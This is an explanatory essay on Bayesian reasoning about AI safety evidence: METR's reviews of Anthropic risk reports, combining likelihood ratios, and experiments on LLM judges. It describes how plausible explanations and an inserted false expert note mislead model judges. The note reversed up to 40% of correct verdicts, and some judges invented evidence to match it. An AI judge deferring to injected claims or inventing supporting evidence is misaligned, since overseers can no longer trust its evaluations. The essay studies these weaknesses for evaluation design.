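Those two judgments are consistent, because the agreement is about the posterior and the doubt about detection is about the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company's checks would look reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A reviewer who was already 90% sure that the risk was low would become 91% sure, and would therefore agree with the company despite learning almost nothing from its checks. It would exaggerate the evidence to write in a headline that METR had confirmed the models were safe,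 but a headline that METR had rejected the report would also mislead readers by hiding the agreement.

The basis for the agreement also matters. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough harm, the next model may change that. Good evidence that a training method produces well-behaved models would be more likely to apply to the next model.

In an earlier and even more explicit review, METR (2026) examined a February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but added that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Part of that evidence was a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of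 public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is informative because people would probably have noticed if the model had done this.

Some safety arguments make it hard to see how much each piece of evidence contributes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the claim that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" into sub-claims. One is that experience with earlier models suggests such misalignment is "unlikely", and another is that experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests it is "somewhat unlikely". Phrases like these give probabilities, and it isn't obvious how to combine them.

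For example, suppose a problem has a prior of 10%, and each of three independent findings would by itself lower this to 5%. Each finding has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, and together they lower the probability to 1.2%. A reader who took the three figures as estimates of the same risk would stay at 5%. A reader who multiplied the three odds of 1:19 would get about 0.015%, which is 80 times too low. Stating the prior once and the three ratios separately would prevent both mistakes.

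Sometimes the public gets only the conclusion. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Outsiders who see only a posterior can't check the reasoning behind it or combine the hidden evidence with their own.

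### Judges that read explanations

Developers often use models to judge other models' answers, which may come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 180 questions about images such as medical scans and charts, each with an answer (96 wrong, 84 right). For each answer, they varied only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini had written.

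| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, so having one is hardly evidence that the answer is right. But the judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when they saw explanations. Cai and colleagues measured how well the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily they accepted answers in general. On average, only the readiness to accept clearly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, however, rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw explanations. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, so the content must have mattered.

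Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers. But an acceptance from these judges is weak evidence that an answer is right, with or without an explanation. By the averages in the table, its likelihood ratio is 1.33 without an explanation and 1.24 with a plain justification, which would raise a 50% probability that the answer is right to 57% and 55%, respectively.

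Cai and colleagues call this "plausibility capture", but the name refers to how plausible the explanation sounds. They did not vary how probable the answers were beforehand, and the judges gave only a verdict. So the experiment shows that judges are suggestible but can't show whether they confuse support with probability.

### A false note from an expert

Some judges can gather their own evidence by running code or querying a database. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four such judges whether an AI agent had completed its task. They added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's earlier majority verdict. When that earlier verdict had been correct, the note reversed it up to 40% of the time, depending on the judge and the type of task. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted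 to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

The judges could not know in advance that the note was false, and an expert's opinion is normally evidence, so the question is how much it should count. In one task, a judge without the note confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and scored the work 0.99. A judge with the note confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. If we treat 0.99 as a probability, the odds of success were 99 to 1. A negative opinion from an expert who is right 90% of the time should reduce those odds to 11 to 1, or a 92% chance of success. The expert would have to be right more than 99% of the time for failure to be more likely than success.

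Brown and colleagues used another model to sort the harmful reversals into three kinds. In one kind, "over-trust", the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges. It is neither a plausibility effect nor simple base-rate neglect, because the judge assesses the evidence correctly before giving the note too much weight.

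The judges also sometimes invented evidence that agreed with the note, or stopped investigating at the first sign that agreed with it. Inventing evidence is closer to the plausibility effect, because the expected conclusion changes what the judge reports seeing, as it did for some of the agents that analyzed vaccine data. Invented evidence accounted for a minority of the Claude judges' reversals, while the smaller judges' errors were spread over all three kinds.

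The Claude judges were more likely to defer to the note on tasks where they took more investigative steps, although this may be because harder tasks require more steps and leave more room for doubt. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also prevented some useful corrections.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 200 pairs of everyday questions and answers, half with the best answer and half with a worse one. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People gave 3,000 plausibility ratings from 1 to 5, and 17 models gave another 13,600.

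The arguments pointed out circumstances that might hold, for example that a dropped glass could bounce if it landed on a trampoline, but contained no new evidence about the situation. On average, arguments in favor raised models' ratings by about 0.6 points and arguments against lowered them by 0.8 to 1.25. People's ratings fell by 0.8 to 0.9 after arguments against. Arguments in favor hardly changed people's average rating, because ratings of the worse answers rose while ratings of the best answers fell. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may take this to mean it is only plausible.

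Most of this is suggestibility again, since nobody rated how strong the arguments were. The condition with both arguments is more revealing. If the two arguments cancel out, the better answer should keep its lead. But the gap between the best and worse answers shrank to between 47% and 62% of its original size for models, depending on the question set and model group, and to 55% and 75% for people. Base-rate neglect would produce this result, but there are other explanations. A reason to doubt an obvious answer may be more informative than another reason to believe it, and people who see both sides may avoid the ends of the scale.

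### Why a judge still needs a prior

A judge that looks only at the evidence in front of it would be easy to exploit. Suppose 1,000 claims each have a 1% chance of being true, and researchers test each one with a study like the one on food coloring. The studies will find a link for 5 of the 10 true claims and 99 of the 990 false ones. A judge that accepts every claim supported by a sound study will accept 104 claims, of which 99 are false. Since models can now write a good argument for nearly anything, they can produce a practically unlimited number of well-argued false claims.

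A judge should therefore use its prior when deciding whether a claim is true, but should count that prior only once, even if the claim also makes it suspicious of the source.

On contested questions, a model that uses a prior will tend to favor the established view, because its prior comes largely from its training text. That view is usually right, but when it is wrong, a model that reports only its verdict will keep rejecting the contested claim as evidence for it builds up, and nobody will see that the evidence has changed. If the model also states its prior, critics can challenge that prior.

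The three-part report can also mislead when people quote only part of it. "Makes the odds five times as high" would make an alarming headline about food coloring. A report for the general public should probably begin with the 5%.
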